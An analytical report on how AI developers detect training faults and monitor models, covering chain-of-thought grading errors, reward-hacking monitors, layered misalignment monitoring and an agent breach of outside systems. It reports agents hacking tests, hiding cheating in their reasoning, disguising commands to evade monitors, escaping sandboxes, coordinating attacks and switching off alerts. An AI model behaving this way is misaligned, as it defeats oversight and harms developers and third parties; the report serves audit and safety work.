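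Some faults disappear when engineers look for them. When Ma's team compared results more often, the chips had less work to do and made fewer errors. Google returned a selection of its defective chips to their manufacturers, who could not reproduce any fault in 36% of them. Mitra and colleagues say this is partly because manufacturers cannot run the same workloads, although some of the returned chips may have been sound. An auditor should therefore give more weight to the original checksums than to a clean retest, which does not prove that a chip was working during the run.

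### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

Software can corrupt a model's output just as silently. In August and September 2025, three bugs, including the token-selection fault that went unnoticed for weeks, overlapped in the systems that serve Claude to users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers only the effects on users, but a similar fault in a sampler would feed bad attempts into reinforcement learning.

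| Bug | What it did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long inputs | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September and reached the last platform by 18 September |
| Output corruption | Gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | From 25 August to 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1, and to 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
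| Token selection | Sometimes dropped the most probable token | From 25 or 26 August (the post-mortem gives both) to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Some users were affected more than others because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted.

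The token-selection bug came from an attempt to fix an older one. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. They later found the cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit calculations that could give different tokens the highest probability. In August they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results. The fault could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before the method and whether debugging tools were on.

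Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks and releases them to a small group of users first, but its evaluations did not reveal the problem. Random variation in benchmark scores helps to explain why. If a model normally gets 70% of 1,000 questions right, its score has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A fault that spoils 0.8% of answers lowers the score by less than 0.6 points, which is well within the noise. The actual drop was probably even smaller, because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. A fault that spoils 16% of answers could lower the score by as much as 11 points, but only if test requests were routed in the same way as users' requests.

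Users noticed the problems before the tests detected them. Complaints increased in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made it harder to find examples to reproduce.

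Anthropic then developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Such a narrow test can be far more sensitive than a benchmark, because Thai characters almost never belong in an answer to an English question, so even a handful stand out. The company replaced the approximate method with a slightly slower exact one, and promised tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy.

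### Graders that saw the chain of thought

A training run can also go wrong even when every calculation is correct. Training with a grader that reads the chain of thought can make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, so developers who want to avoid this remove the chain of thought before passing a trajectory to the grader. If the removal fails, the loss, gradient and reward can all look normal, because the grader still returns plausible scores.

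Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, as the safety organisation Redwood Research describes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same technical error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A reader's comment on the essay quotes a description that limits the error to computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics environments.

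Similar incidents had happened before. A separate error had exposed the reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. Graders had also seen Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

Redwood Research argues that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error, provided the reader knew what to look for. The numbers support this. If 8% of inputs contain the reasoning, the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one is:

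1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

An error that affects 0.01% of inputs has only a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 100, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 inputs. No one would read that many, but a program could search them for text copied from the chain of thought.

A program can also test for exposure directly by changing only the chain of thought in a stored trajectory and grading the trajectory again. If the score changes by more than it does between repeated gradings of the same text, the grader must have had access to the reasoning, directly or indirectly. Redwood estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and building a fairly reliable check a couple of person-weeks. Redwood calls its reconstruction of events inside Anthropic speculative, so these estimates of the time needed are guesses.

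OpenAI found the same kind of fault when it scanned its past training runs with a new automatic detection system. Graders had read the chain of thought during training for several released models, as Redwood reports in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories.

### How much harm did it do?

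OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects, and Redwood Research mostly agrees. The first piece of evidence is that seeing the reasoning hardly changed the scores. In OpenAI's comparison, a grader that saw the chain of thought agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without it agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly.

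The models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training without the fault and got a similar score. This is stronger evidence than a steady score within one run, because it shows what the score would have been without the fault. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Finally, OpenAI looked at experiments in which graders deliberately rewarded or penalised properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. Various amounts of this training did not change those properties. All but one of the experiments applied this pressure to more samples than the accident did for any released model.

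Redwood objects that all this evidence could miss a rare effect. Its example is a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and receives a lower score only in those. Over time, the model might learn to stop mentioning it, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same.

The share of all trajectories involved would be:

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

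That is 1.5 in 100,000. The figure printed in the review, 1.5 in 10,000, is ten times too high. The correction weakens the objection but does not remove it, because frontier training runs are large. If the run involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood suggests it might have, then at the corrected rate 150 million of them would belong to trajectories in which the model was penalised for revealing its goals.

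The comparison of graders is too coarse to detect this. Redwood considers it plausible that graders with slightly different instructions disagree 3% of the time. Distinguishing 3.1% from 3.0% at the usual 5% significance and 80% power would take about 460,000 trajectories in each group. Even then, a difference in the wording of the instructions could produce a gap of that size. A much more efficient test would be to select trajectories in which the model mentions undesirable goals, remove those sentences, and see whether the grader's scores rise. Redwood also asks OpenAI to repeat its training experiments with rare statements of this sort, since confidence and stated motives may respond to training at different speeds.

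Redwood says the investigation removed about 80% of the additional concern the accident caused. It puts the chance that training suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons, and the amount of reinforcement learning is a trade secret. A reader who trusts OpenAI will find the case fairly convincing, but Redwood says it would not convince anyone who suspected the company of selecting favorable evidence.

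Even in the bad scenario, a monitor might still catch harmful actions, because a model would probably have to reason about them to plan them. But developers would lose earlier evidence that the model had harmful goals. Redwood also warns against focusing only on this fault. OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on reasoning that hides motives. Grading only the final answers can also affect the chain of thought. Either effect could be larger than the effect of the accident.

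### Faults that no post-mortem describes

A company can publish a post-mortem only if it has found a fault, understood it and decided to disclose it. In its essay on Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its training from affecting the chain of thought. Redwood follows this subject closely and had heard that OpenAI staff were working hard to prevent such errors, but the later scan showed that the praise was premature.

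Google's hardware data give an idea of how much a series of checks can miss. On one server platform, tests before deployment found 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually identified. Later tests found 29%, and analysis of suspicious events such as crashes found 49%. Only checks built into important software services found the remaining 10%. Nobody knows how many defective machines all of these methods missed.

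Post-mortems are therefore a poor basis for comparing companies. If two companies each have ten faults, and one finds and publishes nine while the other finds and publishes two, the more careful company has the worse public record. An auditor can correct for this by asking each company which runs it scanned, what it scanned for and how many scans found nothing.

The auditor can also test the scan. A laboratory could copy its old training records, insert the chain of thought in several formats into 50 of the copied grader inputs, and run its detection system on the copy. If the system found 48 of the 50, its miss rate for similar exposures would be about 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 14%.

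## Monitoring what models do in training and internal use

A model's misbehavior may not show up in the metrics of a training run, because a model that cheats on a task can earn the same reward as one that solves it. To catch this, developers run monitors during training and internal use. Some are language models that read trajectories, and others are small classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input.

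### Reward hacking in a 2025 training run

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. Baker and colleagues looked for it at OpenAI while a frontier reasoning model was learning to program, and compared monitors that could read the model's reasoning with monitors that could not. The model had to add features to software so that a set of tests would pass. It discovered two shortcuts that worked in nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped tests. The researchers could find both afterwards by searching for fixed strings of text, so they knew how many cases a monitor should have caught.

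The monitor was GPT-4o, a less capable model told to look for cheating. Recall is the true positive rate, and precision is the share of flags that are correct.

| What the monitor saw | Recall, ending early | Recall, skipping tests | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

For every 1,000 hacks, the monitor without access to the reasoning would catch 600 and raise about 140 other flags. With access, it would catch 950 and raise about 280 other flags. Some of those other flags may have been correct, because the monitors looked for any kind of cheating and the text search detected only two kinds.

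In this run, the model often stated its intentions openly. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives "Let's hack" as an example. The monitor found the test-skipping shortcut before the human team did, and hacking fell quickly once engineers closed the loophole.

Baker and colleagues also used the monitor's verdict as part of the reward. They trained a smaller model on tasks where it could edit the tests, despite instructions not to. At first, penalising suspicious reasoning produced a more capable model that cheated no more than before. With further training, the model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and cheat anyway. They warn that even closing loopholes could slightly encourage hidden cheating, because developers close only the loopholes their monitor can find.

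### Coding agents inside OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was one of the company's most powerful models at the time and covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. It read everything the agents had seen and done, including tool calls and the chain of thought. The more severe cases went to a person for review within 30 minutes.

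The monitor caught agents disguising commands to get past other monitors, calling other versions of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had not yet found any real cases of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

How severe a case looks depends partly on how people interpret it. After receiving hundreds of automated messages asking for the time, one agent started writing commands for the sender to run, including one that would delete files. OpenAI thought the agent was extremely confused and not making a serious attempt at prompt injection. Some outside readers thought the agent was trying to make the messages stop.

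The monitor had flagged every problem that employees reported independently, but this is a fairly weak test. If employees had reported 20 cases and the monitor had caught them all, it could still miss up to 14% of such cases, since a monitor with that miss rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Employees also tend to notice conspicuous behaviour, which should be the easiest for a monitor to catch.

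Another objection is that a model might not report a copy of itself. OpenAI's monitoring team agreed this was a concern and said several monitors, including older models, checked each trajectory. Older models may have different blind spots, but they may also understand less of what a newer agent is doing.

The remaining 0.1% of traffic came mainly from custom and local setups. That would be 10,000 sessions out of ten million. An auditor should also ask what a coverage figure is a percentage of. This figure covered only coding traffic, so OpenAI could have reached 100% without monitoring any cybersecurity evaluations.

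### Judging a sequence of actions

A monitor that approves or blocks one action at a time can miss a plan whose individual steps look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model built to work alone for very long periods. On one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, which the company uses for messaging, but the benchmark's instructions asked for results on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour getting past its restrictions to post them there. Earlier models had given up when the restrictions blocked them.

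OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory. If the model seems to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in situations where it had misbehaved before. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity.

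OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the model does not necessarily misbehave in the same way again in this kind of replay. If it misbehaves in 60% of reruns, the other 40% will look safe even when the safeguards do nothing. To allow for this, a tester can repeat each situation with the safeguards off and count how often the misconduct returns.

The severity ratings are debatable too. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. In another, it explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to access some that belonged to its user's colleagues. An auditor could reasonably rate both cases as more severe, because a timeout and access controls, rather than the model's restraint, limited the harm.

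### Rare cases and false alarms

When misbehaviour is rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs ten million trajectories and 100 contain a serious violation. A monitor that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless trajectories will find 90 of the 100, along with about 10,000 false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

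Here π is the share of trajectories with a violation. In the example, the precision is about 0.9%.

A second monitor can re-examine everything the first one flags. If it catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, these are the results:

| Stage | Real cases | Harmless trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| After the first monitor | 90 | About 10,000 |
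| After the second monitor | 81 | About 100 |

Now about 45% of the alerts are real. If a person needs ten minutes to review each alert, total review time falls from about 1,680 hours to 30. Even if the second monitor costs 100 times as much per trajectory as the first, running it only on flagged cases adds about 10% to the monitoring bill.

The calculation assumes the two monitors make independent errors. In practice, both may flag the same harmless session for the same reason, as when a legitimate security test contains many mentions of attacks. If the second monitor wrongly flagged 20% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 false alarms would remain.

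The second monitor can't recover the ten real cases that the first one missed, because it never receives them, so it makes sense to make the first monitor oversensitive. If the first monitor caught 99% of the violations and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless trajectories, the second would confirm 89 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A third monitor with the same error rates as the second would leave 80 real cases and about 10 false alarms.

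The rates in Baker's study look much better than this because cheating was common in the training run. If one attempt in ten contained a hack, a recall of 95% and a precision of 77% would mean that the monitor wrongly flagged about 3% of the other attempts. With the same error rates but only one violation in 100,000 trajectories, about one flag in 3,300 would be correct.

### OpenAI's layers of monitors

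OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a staged system of this kind. It begins with activation classifiers, also called activation probes, which check the model's internal activity at every token it generates. In its simplest form, such a probe multiplies each activation h by a learned weight w and adds up the results:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

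The probe raises a flag if s exceeds a threshold. Developers can find useful weights by comparing activations from examples with and without the behaviour they want to detect. The calculation takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. A probe also doesn't depend on what the model writes, which matters more now that GPT-6 Astra shows a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to its system card, as quoted by Gizmodo.

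Checking every token gives a probe many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags one token in a million, and the errors are independent, about 1% of harmless trajectories of 10,000 tokens will set off an alarm. Reducing this to 0.1% would require an error rate of about one in ten million. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so real errors tend to cluster and affect fewer trajectories than independent errors would.

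Suspicious cases go to automated investigators, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a problem. If a critical security violation seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after the first sign of a problem, or longer if the early monitors are slow to detect it.

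In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools that involved models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors. Total compute would rise by 2% if OpenAI monitors 10% of it, and by 12% if it monitors 60%.

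OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from 29 October, divides the system into four numbered layers followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* describe them in detail:

| Layer | What it examines |
|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
| 1. Model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
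| 2. Investigative agent | The agent's full history, with the option of running code to check evidence |
| 3. Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript together with network records and other system data |
| Human response | Alerts that may require someone to intervene |

Layer 2 has a security investigator to look for incidents that may need an immediate response, and an alignment investigator to look for behaviour worth studying. This separation lets OpenAI collect odd but harmless cases without paging staff.

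OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. Meanwhile, it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. If the reviewer catches 90% of the cases it sees, this sample would have a 37% chance of revealing at least one of the ten real cases that the first monitor missed in the earlier example. For a new type of misbehaviour that occurred 65 times and always escaped the probes, the chance would be 95%.

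The sample would add about 5,000 false alarms, because it would contain about 500,000 trajectories and the reviewer would wrongly flag 1% of them. The two-stage calculation had only 100. The later layers would have to remove most of the added false alarms before they reach a person.

NDTV Profit reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window, the text it can process at once. Turns can last for hours, so if an agent breaks a rule ten minutes into a six-hour turn and never summarises, the violation goes unreviewed for almost six hours. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart, which would reduce the average wait to about 15 minutes.

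OpenAI's October coverage figures are hard to compare with its August rules. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra, and "most workloads" for models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably belongs to the wider group, but in August OpenAI required monitoring for all of Sol's training and evaluations with tools. The October figure may include other kinds of work, or OpenAI may not have fully implemented the August rule. An auditor could resolve this by asking for a list of unmonitored workloads.

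### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI built much of this system after agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model used only inside OpenAI powered most of the attack. Diario TI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said the events did not affect customer data.

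OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the cybersecurity evaluations where the incident began. The company had concentrated on internal use and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest. Its staff nevertheless saw several warning signs. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it should not have |
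| 27 June | A security tool reports unusual network activity. Responders trace it to an evaluation and see the message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After a server fails, OpenAI blocks the routes the agents had used. Leaders responsible for incidents don't know about the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
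| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to stop its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI matches credentials from the two incidents and realises that its agents attacked Hugging Face |

OpenAI's staff noticed the behaviour first, about six weeks before the attack, but Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The alert on 27 June worked, and responders correctly traced its source. The mistake was letting the run continue and not telling the people who could have stopped it. More sensitive monitoring would not have corrected that decision. An auditor needs a record of who received each alert, what they decided and why.

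OpenAI says in its summary that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, but in the full report it says they "could have".

Outsiders were able to reconstruct much of what the agents did from the records. In August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

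The number of messages is easier to establish than the agents' motives. Evidence about motives comes largely from what the agents wrote, and the resampling of blackmail decisions showed that a stated motive may have little effect on what a model does. Still, METR published excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so readers can judge some of that evidence themselves. OpenAI's technical report contains almost no such excerpts. METR's investigation excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI remains the main source on that attack.

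The messages also show a limitation of monitors that judge each trajectory separately. Each agent exchanged about 58 messages and files on average. A monitor reading one agent's record might see only a request for help or a useful tip, while the combined records would show hundreds of agents dividing up an attack. Investigators therefore need shared timestamps and a way to identify which agent wrote each message.

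Large groups should be easier to detect in that a monitor has more chances to flag at least one member. If a monitor had only a 1% chance of flagging each of the 700 attackers, and its errors were independent, it would have a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one. The errors probably would not be independent, because the agents were all doing similar things and the monitor could miss them all for the same reason. A monitor that catches a group of 700 conspicuous agents may also still miss a single agent that acts carefully.

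OpenAI identified four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Some early tasks were impossible because files were missing, and agents stuck on them looked for help elsewhere. Checking that tasks can be solved, as Kirgis and colleagues did for the simulated airline desk, can therefore prevent misbehaviour as well as misleading scores.

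### A replay and a live alert

OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring system on the recorded activity from the incident. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to stop the agents before they reached any outside service. The 30 hours must relate to the July escape, because OpenAI's August report dates the first unauthorised internet access to May.

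These are OpenAI's own claims, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the replay has appeared. The engineers knew what had happened when they designed the new system, so the replay may overstate how well it would catch an unfamiliar incident. A stricter test would be to freeze the monitors and then run them on an incident that nobody had used to develop them.

In OpenAI's earlier test, the model acted again and might have behaved differently. A replay of stored records avoids this problem because the recorded agents always take the same actions. But they also can't react to being stopped, so the replay doesn't show what 1,200 agents would have done if the response team had shut down only some of them.

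The alert time is useful only when reported with the number of false alarms. Responders could have investigated the real alert immediately if the new settings had produced two other urgent alerts that day, but it could have waited for hours if there had been 200 others. A replay also can't show what the responders would have decided. The stricter rule about pausing is meant to prevent a repeat of the June decision, and the company could test it with unannounced drills.

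In September, a model in training reached the live internet from an environment meant to be isolated. OpenAI says its monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. The company paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days to strengthen its safeguards, and resumed on 1 October.

This is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew the incident was coming, but it is still a single case. A system that caught only half of such escapes would have had an even chance of catching this one, and OpenAI might not know about any others it missed. The model had already reached the internet by the time anyone responded, so the monitors limited the incident but did not prevent it.

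OpenAI's October report lists other tests of the monitoring system, including simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the monitors. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports on an outside red-teaming exercise that covered the system as it stood on 21 July.

### Comparing flags over time

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), from December, includes monitoring during training and internal use among its methods, together with fixed evaluations and adversarial audits. Comparing the number of flags at different stages of a run could show whether training is making a model behave worse, but small counts are noisy. Suppose a monitor flags 20 of 100,000 attempts early in the run and 35 of 100,000 later. The standard error of the difference is about:

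√(20 + 35) ≈ 7.4

The increase of 15 is therefore only about two standard errors. It deserves a closer look, though chance could explain it.

The comparison also requires the same monitor at both stages. If OpenAI upgraded the monitor halfway through, the number of flags could rise even if the model had not changed. Running the new monitor on stored trajectories from before the upgrade would separate the effect of the upgrade from any change in the model. To do this, OpenAI has to keep a sample of unflagged trajectories as well as the flagged ones, because the old monitor may have missed cases that the new one can find.

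Agents may be able to change the software that monitors them. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI's agents did this during two internal coding tasks, and that the company does not yet have a satisfying explanation. A week without alerts could therefore mean that nothing happened or that the alerts were off. Developers can tell the difference by regularly using a system the agents can't access to insert a harmless test case that should set off an alert.

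### Other developers

When OpenAI published its March report, a member of its monitoring team wrote that other laboratories seemed to be doing worse in resources, coverage and capability. This was an employee's impression of competitors, and measuring the differences would be difficult without a common definition of coverage.

Other companies have had similar incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Slow detection, investigation and notifying the victims could each explain part of the delay between the earliest evaluation and the disclosure. To compare Anthropic's monitoring with OpenAI's, an auditor would need the dates of the first breach, the first alert and the first human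 review.

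## What laboratories let auditors check

The dates needed to compare Anthropic's monitoring with OpenAI's are in the companies' own records. An auditor's access to such records depends on who employs the auditor, what the company has agreed to and, in a few cases, the law.

### Auditors inside the company

An internal audit function checks whether a company's controls work. Gomez and colleagues examine how an AI developer could set one up. A chief audit executive would propose a plan based on the company's main risks, and the board would approve it. The auditors could be employees, outside specialists or a mixture. They could work at three levels, which differ in cost and in how quickly the findings go out of date:

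| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, reliability of safeguards | Fast | High | High |
| Systems around the model | Access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, escalation | Slowly | Low | Low |

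Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. A yearly audit of the newest model would therefore cover about one release in three, but a yearly check of who has the authority to stop a training run would stay valid longer.

The auditors would draw on four kinds of information: structural (policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and the design of controls), operational (interviews, incident records and internal test results) and technical (evaluations, logs, monitoring systems and code). For example, OpenAI said in March that its monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. To check this, an internal auditor could read the policy that defines coding traffic, study how the monitor receives sessions, and ask engineers which setups bypass it. The auditor could then compare the monitor's records with the server logs. If the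 servers had handled a million sessions and the monitor had reviewed 990,000, coverage would be 99%, and ten times as many sessions would have gone unreviewed as the company's figure implied.

An internal team with full access could investigate all four audit questions. But it would report to the board, so outsiders would learn only what the company chose to publish.

### Four levels of assurance

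Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for external audits, which express how much confidence an audit justifies. AAL-1 corresponds to the industry's best practice as of January 2026. At this level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and assess risks across the whole company. AAL-3 involves still fewer assumptions and wider coverage. At AAL-4, auditors can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

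The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It considers the two highest levels infeasible at present, for technical and organisational reasons. An auditor today might catch a company that had doctored its logs, but a clean audit can't rule out tampering.

To keep auditors independent, the paper also recommends that they disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It recommends a cooling-off period for people who move between laboratories and auditors. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which carry out assessments of this kind and so have an interest in the demand for them.

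### Can data replace access?

Companies resist giving outsiders access to a model's internals because it could expose trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do three auditing tasks. For each task, they varied how many of the model's layers the probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and its size.

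In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Data and probe size mattered more than access, which makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. If a model approves half the applicants in each group, the estimated gap has a standard error of 10 percentage points with 50 queries per group. With 5,000 per group, the error falls to 1 point, and looking inside the model adds little.

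Access mattered much more when the developer could cheat by reporting the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5. Averaged over the other settings, adding the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05. Detecting this cheating resembles checking whether a logged output came from the stated model and input. But the classifiers had only five inputs, and a long answer from a language model contains far more information about its prompt than a yes or no does.

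The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. These are the average AUROC values:

| Transcripts | Without hidden layers | With one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 30 times as many transcripts but no access to hidden layers did slightly worse than one who could see a single layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so a company could give an auditor most of the benefit by sharing one layer. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to recognise from the text.

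The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie it was close to chance, and more training transcripts often made the results worse. This result is more relevant to an auditor looking for deception that arose by accident, because nobody would have labelled examples of it. The finding that computing power mattered little comes only from probes with at most 30,000 parameters. Resampling a model's reasoning would take far more computing power.

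### Access before November 2026

Outside testing used to happen shortly before a release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough, because serious problems may arise while a company is using the model internally, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The Hugging Face attack supports the argument, because it began in an internal evaluation and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

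For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided what non-public information METR could include in the public version.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had only two days at first. Later visits brought the total to six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators could read what the agents had written, but they could not query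 the main model involved, so they could not resample its reasoning to test whether its stated motives had influenced its actions.

To read all 70,000 messages and files in their six days on site, the three investigators would each have had to get through about 3,900 a day, or eight a minute over an eight-hour day. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' analyses often left out important details or were wrong.

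The red-teaming exercise that Rein and Kaufman describe took place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers were accompanied on site by OpenAI staff and used company devices that never left the premises. They found weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed these in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

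OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two organisations could not independently disclose what it had redacted. If a part of the system is missing from the summary, a reader can't tell whether the researchers found nothing there, never looked or had to leave it out. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

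### Four assessments at OpenAI

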